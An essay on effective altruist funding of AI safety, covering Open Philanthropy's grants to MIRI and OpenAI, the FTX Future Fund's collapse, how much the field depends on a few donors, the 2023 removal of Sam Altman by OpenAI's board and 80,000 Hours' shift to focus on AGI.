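Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft of Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and agreed that most of its complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly. In the comments, he joked that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying". When he became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice.

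Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation, but he still disagreed with Karnofsky on tool AI. He replied that calling a system a tool doesn't make it much easier to get the underlying mathematics right. A commenter who was a system administrator said that whenever one of their programs answered questions reliably, they let it act with as little human input as possible, because that saved work. This point has held up better than Karnofsky's forecast. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes AI systems that do significant parts of engineering work themselves.

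### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's scepticism depended heavily on how few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments. He assumed that the experts had good objections and weren't bothering to state them. His 2016 Open Philanthropy document *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* describes how he gave up that assumption.

In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Those people's colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the concerns. In January 2014 he and his own colleagues began a brief investigation of AI risk. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same arguments as MIRI, and would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would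 ignore or pan it. Instead it drew a lot of praise, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem in giving AI systems the right values.

No AI researcher Karnofsky came across defended his distinction between tools and agents. He was also learning about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions and seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and what he heard from it convinced him that there were no strong hidden objections.

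Karnofsky decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise. As far as he knew, nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks from advanced AI than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. For a while he worried that he had changed his mind too late, since Elon Musk had just given money to the field and others might follow. In 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to fund the Future of Life Institute's call for research proposals, and hired Daniel Dewey, previously at FHI, to survey the field. In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI would be a major priority. He called it a larger bet than Open Philanthropy was placing on any other cause that year, though not necessarily in money.

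Karnofsky's opinion of effective altruists rose at the same time. He had long discounted some of those he met because they reached very unusual conclusions by simple logic, without much investigation. But Karnofsky (2016) explains in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that they had been early to focus on AI, and that other causes they were excited about, such as farm animal welfare, also held up when his staff looked into them. He came to regard the movement as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group".

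Karnofsky's reasoning was somewhat circular, as he acknowledges when he writes that his changes of mind partly drove one another. He trusted effective altruists more because they seemed right about AI, and trusted the arguments about AI more because careful effective altruists made them. The reception of *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference were outside evidence, but mainly that nobody had refuted the arguments. If AI researchers had barely thought about the question, their failure to produce a good objection is weak evidence that none exists.

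Open Philanthropy was also designed to give great weight to a few people's judgements. Karnofsky defends this by comparing it to a hedge fund, where the investments should change when the leaders' view of the world changes. However, donors to AI safety may have to wait decades to find out whether the leaders were right, whereas a hedge fund's investors find out fairly soon.

### A grant made with strong reservations

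In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. MIRI (2016) announced it as its largest grant to date and hoped that, with other donations, it could double its research team. The decision mainly reflected the opinions of Karnofsky, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation. Four years earlier, Karnofsky had advised donors not to give to MIRI.

Open Philanthropy had gone to unusual lengths to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five recent results. Four were about logical uncertainty, or how confident a computer should be in a mathematical statement it lacks the time to check. The fifth was about how a system can reason reliably about programs like itself. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the work of reviewing the four papers that had been written. Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Eight outside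 academics also took part, and Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were unimpressed by MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy summarised their impression by comparing the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the work was good, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The prediction came true, but it would also have come true if the work was weak.

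Open Philanthropy turned down a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave several reasons for still making a smaller grant. It thought it might have misjudged the research, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about it. MIRI had described the problem of AI values in detail as early as 2001. MIRI had also spent a lot of staff time on the review and was "particularly well-aligned with our values, particularly with respect to effective altruism".

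Open Philanthropy openly counted MIRI's tie to effective altruism in its favour, but this wasn't enough to win MIRI the larger grant. The next year Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. The other advisers' views on balance still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, but it reasoned that MIRI's approach had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. This is closer to the thinking Karnofsky had criticised in 2012 than to GiveWell's demand for proven results, though he and his colleagues had now examined the work closely and no longer took the small chance on trust.

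In February 2019, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a further $2,652,500 over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* names the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the grant's investigator. This committee's judgements also set the size of the Oxford office grants. By then, effective altruists were helping to decide, in that capacity, how much an AI safety laboratory should get.

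### Research, policy and the supply of people

In 2011, GiveWell began looking beyond proven charities through a project called GiveWell Labs, which grew into Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's AI work now covers technical safety and governance. A separate programme builds what it calls capacity, meaning people and organisations able to work on catastrophic risks.

Technical grants pay for research on making AI systems safe. In early 2025 Coefficient Giving's technical team decided that the field's main shortage was now money and talent rather than ideas worth testing. It published a detailed call for proposals and changed its approval process to move faster. Technical giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

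Governance grants support work on laws, standards and international agreements. For instance, Open Philanthropy gave $11.5 million over two years to a think tank that studies AI standards and the control of computing power, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the grant record, *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*.

The capacity programme pays for training, fellowships and careers. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a grant of about $1 million to ARENA, a course that teaches engineering skills for technical safety jobs. Coefficient Giving also offers scholarships, support for group organisers, and money for people changing careers. The programme is mostly field-building, though *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, a listing on effectivealtruism.org, includes increased engagement with EA as one way these grants might do good.

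In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100. Berger discloses that his wife joined MATS as a research manager in December 2025. Her job began several years after the original grant, so it can't have influenced that decision, but it gives him a conflict of interest in any new grant to MATS.

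There is no equally firm yearly total for governance or capacity. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, gives the closest available figure, an estimate of $400 million for all of Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025. Subtracting the technical grants leaves about $243 million. But the bulletin counts 226 grants in total, while Coefficient counts more than 200 in technical safety alone, so the two figures are very unlikely to come from the same list. The $400 million also includes a general fund for catastrophic risks, some of which may have gone to work on risks other than AI.

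Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, more than in any earlier year. If the bulletin is roughly right, about two-fifths of that went to AI safety.

### The FTX Future Fund in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist who had said he meant to give away nearly all his wealth. His foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly up to $1 billion.

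Nick Beckstead, MacAskill, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the former FHI intern Leopold Aschenbrenner ran the Future Fund. Beckstead, the chief executive of the FTX Foundation, had led Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI. He and MacAskill also sat on boards at Effective Ventures, which housed CEA and received FTX money. Although the field had gained a second large donor, much of the judgement behind the grants came from the same small circle.

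The Future Fund's main experiment was regranting. Its staff thought that large funders often miss the best opportunities, so they gave part-time grantmakers budgets, mostly between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend at their own discretion over about six months. The first group had 21 regrantors. A regrantor might know of a promising student or a tiny laboratory long before a foundation did, and could fund them without requiring a long application.

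In April, Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round, of which about $500 million came from Bankman-Fried's companies. They invested this money in shares, separately from the Future Fund's grants, and it was several times the total the fund would give away.

The Future Fund team, which had run an open call for applications, reported on its progress at the end of June. Staff described their aim for the year as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". In September they offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change their minds about how soon advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. By October the grants on the fund's website added up to about $133 million, though the EA Forum gives the total as around $100 million. AI safety recipients of FTX money included the Center for AI Safety, which got $6.5 million between May and September, and Christiano's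 Alignment Research Center, which got $1.25 million.

FTX ran out of money to repay its customers, and on 10 November all five members of the Future Fund team resigned. They wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity of the business funding their grants, and that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

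The FTX Future Fund's regranting programme spread decisions among dozens of people, which protected the fund against poor judgement by its staff. But all the money came from one man, so regranting did not protect recipients against his financial failure.

### Money that recipients had to return

FTX's bankruptcy caused trouble for groups that had already received grants, as well as for people who lost promised ones. In the United States, a bankruptcy estate can try to recover money that an insolvent company gave away in the two years before it filed, if the company received nothing of similar value in return. Charitable gifts meet that last condition almost by definition, so these groups, some of which had already spent the money, faced claims from FTX's creditors.

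Effective Ventures agreed in December 2023 to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In autumn 2023, the estate went to court to get records of the payments made to the Center for AI Safety. The Alignment Research Center decided to return its grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

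FTX's estate sold its Anthropic shares in two batches in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, well over twice what FTX had paid. It sold the last of them more than two years before Anthropic's stock market listing. The money went towards repaying creditors, and none of it paid for the outstanding grants.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding. This helped some of them but left them dependent on the one remaining donor of that size.

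### Dependence on a few donors

The figures below come from the summer 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the best public estimate of how concentrated the money is today. Manifund is a grant platform that appears in its own table. It warns that many of the numbers are guesses and that some dollars appear twice, such as those Coefficient gives to another grantmaker. The totals include several smaller funders, and the last two rows are sums from the bulletin's figures.

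| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn pays for | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| All listed funders | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |
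| Coefficient's share | about 73% | about 56% |

Coefficient's share for 2026 is especially uncertain. Berger warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, because his staff might spend their time building organisations that could absorb more money later. If Coefficient gave $400 million again, as it did in 2025, and the others gave as much as expected, its share would fall to about a third. The estimate for Longview is double what it moved in the first half of the year, so it could easily be wrong too.

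There are also fewer independent donors than funders. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme that Oliver Habryka announced in 2026, gets its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and an existing EA fund, among others. Manifund still uses the Future Fund's method of letting regrantors make their own decisions, but it expects to give only about $6 million this year.

A recipient with several funders can still get most of its money from one. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit that does AI safety research, names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a single grant of $28.7 million over three years from Coefficient in September 2025. If "over $30 million" means 30 or 31, that grant is more than nine-tenths of the total. FAR.AI could probably carry on if it lost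 any one of its other funders.

### What a grantee can safely say

A grantee that depends on one donor may avoid criticising it, or may choose research it expects the donor to like. This is hard to test, because self-censorship leaves no record. A grant write-up only summarises the grant, so it can't rule out private conditions either. But Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI shows how pressure could arise without any formal restriction.

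Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and thought this had put mainstream researchers off AI safety. It planned to raise some of its concerns with MIRI's staff. It also wrote that it would probably stop renewing its support within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. Whatever Open Philanthropy intended, any director who read those passages together would think about how the organisation spoke in public.

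MIRI's staff read Open Philanthropy's assessment before publication, and Open Philanthropy linked to MIRI's comments on the review as well as to the outside reviews of MIRI's published work. Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI's unusual views as a reason to fund it, saying the field needed some people to look for ways that standard approaches could fail. This is good evidence that a grantee could disagree with Open Philanthropy about AI, but weaker evidence that one could attack Open Philanthropy's own conduct and keep its grant.

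A large donor's opinion also affects other donors. Open Philanthropy published its assessment partly because it expected donors to be interested, and in 2016 it held back partly because it feared that a big grant would look like an endorsement. When one funder has spent far more time than anyone else judging a field, smaller donors may sensibly copy it, which also spreads its mistakes.

One remedy is for a donor to limit its share of a recipient's budget. Coefficient and Good Ventures cover at most 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses, according to GiveWell (2017), but they aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. A cap is easier to apply to GiveWell because it has many other donors. If Open Philanthropy had capped its support for an AI safety group at 20% in 2016, the group might have been left short of money.

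### How the donors reply

Coefficient agrees that the field needs other funders. In an appeal to philanthropists, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, it argues that the field gets far too little money for the size of the risks and should not rely on a few major donors. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it was moving from working with one main philanthropic partner to advising several.

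Coefficient is raising more money from donors other than Good Ventures, but more of it has gone to global health than to AI. These donors provided more than $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025, over twice as much as the year before. Good Ventures still provided roughly four-fifths. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that outside donors had given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, mostly for global health.

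Berger also worries about funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees "almost like subcontractors". He describes Coefficient's approach to AI as spreading its bets, with no single theory of how to make the technology go well. This helps if an idea about research turns out to be wrong, but it doesn't protect grantees if Moskovitz and Tuna change their priorities or lose their money. To address that risk, Berger plans to bring in more donors.

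The largest new sources of money are the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic shareholders, who are expected to give billions. A safety group that replaced half of its Coefficient grant with money from either source would depend less on one couple's decisions but more on the share price of a company whose products it might need to criticise.

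## The OpenAI grant, its board seats and the vote of November 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. The grant was sixty times what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI the year before, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky. He had left the board by November 2023, but two other directors had ties to effective altruism, and both voted that month to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and both directors lost their seats.

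### What the $30 million was for

OpenAI was then a non-profit, and most of its work went into making AI more capable. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI first approached the grantmaker about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed giving $10 million a year for three years in general support, not tied to safety projects. Under this proposal, Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

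Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups such as FHI. It thought safety work at a leading laboratory would make the subject more respectable and offer better careers to people who wanted to work on it.

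This plan relied on Open Philanthropy's forecast that, if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. OpenAI had launched with an emphasis on distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

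Open Philanthropy also wrote that it would judge the grant partly by whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. At the end of the three years, it planned to review more fully whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

Open Philanthropy disclosed several personal ties on the grant page. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI, technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky's housemates. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable partners largely on its technical advisers' views, and it does not say whether Amodei and Christiano recused themselves. The disclosure allowed readers to take the conflict of interest into account, but the advice may not have been independent.

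### The directors with EA ties

| Director | Time on OpenAI's board | Roles in EA bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | 2017 to 2021 | Co-founder of GiveWell; led Open Philanthropy while on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 to November 2023 | On the UK board of Effective Ventures in November 2023 |
| Helen Toner | 2021 to November 2023 | Earlier worked at GiveWell with Karnofsky; also had a past association with Open Philanthropy |

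Karnofsky left the board in the year that his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic with her brother and other former OpenAI staff. He probably left because his marriage to a founder of a rival company would have been an obvious conflict of interest, though this is an inference.

Karnofsky invited Toner to join the board, according to the interview *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*. The grant's three years were over by then. Its published terms had offered the seat to Karnofsky by name and gave Open Philanthropy no right to choose a successor. Toner therefore seems to have owed her seat to a relationship the grant had helped to build, rather than to the grant itself. In 2023 she worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, so she had held her EA and AI posts one after the other.

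McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, held her board seat at the same time. *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, an EA Forum post, identified her as a board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed CEA. She joined OpenAI's board during Karnofsky's term, but that doesn't show that he arranged her appointment.

### How the board came to vote

The fullest account of the vote's origins comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. Lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 for a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. A LessWrong user posted parts of the testimony as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. The account relies on Sutskever's memory, though he would have risked prosecution by lying under oath.

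Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. That happened after several directors left in quick succession. Six remained: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. If removal required a simple majority of the six, it needed the votes of all four directors other than Altman and Brockman.

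In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic, and thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for an OpenAI director. He talked to Altman about asking her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. By mid-November he had joined her in removing Altman.

In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Toner too said the decision began with Sutskever, who contacted her to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Sutskever then discussed Altman with the three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, asked him for supporting screenshots.

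He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of consistently lying, undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He told a lawyer that the action he had thought appropriate was "termination". He sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

On 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with directors, which had made it harder for them to do their job (OpenAI, 2023). Brockman lost his place as chairman. The directors had badly misjudged the staff, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. McCauley testified that the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

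Executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back. Sutskever testified that he signed a letter calling for Altman's return to try to save the company. On 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

### The case for an effective altruist motive

Fortune (2023) reported that Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication. Khosla had money at stake and was offering an interpretation rather than inside knowledge, but later testimony gave his interpretation more support.

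Most of that support concerns the weekend after the vote. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, and remembered Toner as the director who supported it most. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately. Drew reported the same testimony in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* for The Information, a technology news site.

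Sutskever also testified under oath that when executives told the board that OpenAI's destruction would betray its mission, Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. That reply is compatible with a belief that a dangerous AI company is worse than none. It also follows from OpenAI's structure, since the board's duty was to the mission of benefiting humanity and not to the survival of the business.

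During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about connections from Toner to Open Philanthropy, from there to Karnofsky, and from him to the Amodeis and Anthropic. Sutskever confirmed most of these connections, some only vaguely. He did not testify that they explained the vote, so the claim that they did remains an inference.

After dismissing Altman, the directors were willing to consider a merger with Anthropic. They risked losing OpenAI's staff, so they had ordinary reasons to look for another company that could take over, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well. But Toner was supporting a deal that would have put her former boss's wife and brother-in-law in charge of OpenAI, and the board could hardly handle that conflict of interest with the care it needed over a weekend.

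### The evidence that the cause was distrust

Effective altruists could not have removed Altman by themselves. The EA Forum post named only Toner and McCauley as associated with the movement, and they needed the votes of both D'Angelo and Sutskever. For a year, Sutskever had wanted Altman removed, and he had recently supported removing one of the two women from the board.

Toner and McCauley both gave their reasons under oath. Toner described a pattern of behaviour related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley cited resistance to oversight, lies and concerns that senior leaders had raised, and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them. Neither mentioned effective altruism in the testimony described by Ortutay and O'Brien and by The Mendocino Voice.

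Toner had given more detail in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, speaking from memory and not under oath. According to the EA Forum post *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, she said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter and that Altman had not told directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* adds that she accused him of lying to other directors to get her off the board, which matched earlier newspaper reports. Sutskever's testimony confirms that he and Altman discussed her removal, but not that Altman lied about it.

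The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board, conducting dozens of interviews and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board's decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

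OpenAI had an interest in clearing its chief executive, and it never published the full report. The summary nevertheless included findings that favoured the old board. WilmerHale judged that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). But WilmerHale also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

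WilmerHale separated trust from safety more sharply than the testimony does. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when lawyers asked whether he had been telling the truth. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode, under a heading about lying. A director who believed that advanced AI could kill everyone might take a false statement about a safety check more seriously than one who didn't. EA ideas may have influenced Toner and McCauley in this way, but that is also an inference, since a director with no interest in existential risk could object to the same conduct.

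Sutskever acknowledged that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati and that he had not checked her claims with the people they concerned. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and WilmerHale found that the directors had made no full inquiry and given Altman no chance to respond. Murati has since testified first-hand to some of the memo's claims. She said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

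Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. These ties are a reason for some caution about his account of Toner and Anthropic. His claims about Altman are more credible in this respect, because they could only hurt OpenAI.

The trial did not settle why the board acted, because Musk's claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. On the evidence so far, the directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted him. The effort began with a co-founder who objected to how Altman ran the company, and people with EA ties supplied half the votes.

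### What the board seat achieved

Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI would matter, and by May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion. The grant gave Karnofsky regular access to OpenAI's leaders for about four years. It is much less clear that this changed anything OpenAI did, which was the test Open Philanthropy had set. One commenter in the EA Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* argued that it is hard to establish what difference any single director makes.

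The events of 2023 showed the limits of a director's power. According to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*, Altman said on a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own.

After the vote, the board lost both directors with EA ties. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI, and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such systems under human control. The new board did set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and strengthen the conflict-of-interest policy. These reforms are useful but fall far short of the influence over safety that Open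 Philanthropy had wanted.

A defender of the grant could argue that the money mattered little in the long run. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 300 times what Open Philanthropy gave. If OpenAI was going to become powerful anyway, $30 million was a low price for putting someone worried about catastrophe on its board. Karnofsky was also a director in 2019, when OpenAI restructured to raise capital but left the non-profit in control. That structure later allowed three independent directors with no shares in the company to join Sutskever, who did have a stake, in dismissing its chief executive. If Karnofsky helped to preserve the non-profit's control, this may have been the most valuable result of his seat, but his part in the decision is not publicly documented.

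The case that the grant helped a company race rests first on its timing. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, then left the board in 2018 and withdrew his support. Open Philanthropy gave $10 million a year over the same period, when OpenAI mostly worked on making AI more capable, so the money mattered far more then than a comparison with Microsoft's funding suggests. However, a participant in the EA Forum thread described Altman as relaxed about whether Open Philanthropy joined, which makes it less likely that OpenAI depended on the grant.

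OpenAI may have gained more from Open Philanthropy's endorsement than from the money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the benefit must be Open Philanthropy's backing of it as a safety venture. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Researchers who worried about AI could take the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work, and Open Philanthropy had hoped to improve safety careers there. Some of those researchers would have made OpenAI's systems safer, but they could also have made the company more capable and more trusted.

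The endorsement more plausibly did harm than the money did, although nobody has measured how many people it drew to OpenAI. The defence of the grant relies on what Karnofsky did in board meetings. Open Philanthropy could strengthen that defence by publishing what he argued for and what OpenAI did differently as a result. However, the commenter who doubted that anyone could isolate a director's influence was also unsure how much could legally be made public.

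## What 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism decided about AI

80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) influence people who are choosing which problem to work on. In August 2024, CEA said it would keep promoting the principles of effective altruism and supporting several causes. Seven months later, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.

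### 80,000 Hours narrows its work

Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director until 2017, posted the announcement on the EA Forum on 20 March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, Bowerman (2025) said the organisation would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work towards a safe transition to a world with AGI, and would keep its existing material online.

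80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. The website version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains why the organisation now wanted to act on that ranking more fully. Staff thought companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so people who entered the field soon could still shape them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, which it wanted to do before anything else.

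Its programmes changed by different amounts:

| Programme | Plan from March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Articles | Probably none on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future |
| Podcast | A much higher bar for unrelated topics, after years of covering many subjects |
| Job board | Still lists jobs in other causes, but with a higher bar |
| Advising | Little change, since advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk |
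| Career guide | Goes ahead as a book with a professional publisher |

The differences arise because listing a job in global health takes little time away from finding jobs in AI, while writing an article about global health takes time that could go to one about AI. 80,000 Hours also judged work by how much it would help AI go well, rather than how closely it concerned AI, so work on engineered pandemics could still qualify. It planned to hire more people, especially to produce content, but the announcement set no targets for staff or spending. A newcomer to the movement complained in *80,000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* that members had had no say. They understood that roughly 80% of new content would be about AGI.

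A commenter who was excited about the new direction still wanted a separate organisation to pursue it. 80,000 Hours had spent thirteen years building its advice, search traffic and people's trust, and the commenter thought smaller projects could not soon replace it for people interested in other causes. The commenter also argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work now, whether or not those experts believed the forecast.

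In its reply on the forum, 80,000 Hours said that it had considered a separate website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with the staff and website it already had, and that website did not convey how urgent the organisation thought AI was. It conceded that it might lose some of its traditional audience, which could even reduce its impact on AI. The point about honesty is good, because a careers adviser shouldn't hide its main conclusion from the people it advises. But it is less help to someone who wants up-to-date advice on a career in nuclear security. 80,000 Hours hoped that others would start new projects for such people.

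The decision also depends on a forecast that could be wrong. A forum user, untanglerfish, proposed that 80,000 Hours promise to return to a broad focus if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours had already said it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, but would need fairly strong reasons to change it. A published test would have made it harder for 80,000 Hours to explain away a failed forecast.

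### CEA keeps several causes

CEA's board was also open to other strategies when it was looking for a new chief executive. It chose Zach Robinson from Open Philanthropy, where he had managed grant programmes in global health and farm animal welfare. Robinson wrote in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that "EA is not AI safety; EA is not longtermism". CEA would promote ways of thinking, such as impartiality between people near and far, and leave members to work out which cause they favoured.

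He gave his own career as an example. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, and Robinson had thought AI safety was a delusion of privileged people in the tech industry. He began to take it seriously only after many hours of talking to effective altruists, who shared his values and were often vegans giving a tenth of their income to the poor. He also cited a 2019 survey in which 42% of respondents had changed their top cause since joining the movement. He added that AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to press companies for voluntary commitments.

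This is a reason for people who care only about AI to want a broad movement, since it can recruit people whom a narrower one would put off. But the evidence is weak, because Robinson's story is one case and the survey figure doesn't show that the movement's discussions caused anyone to change their mind.

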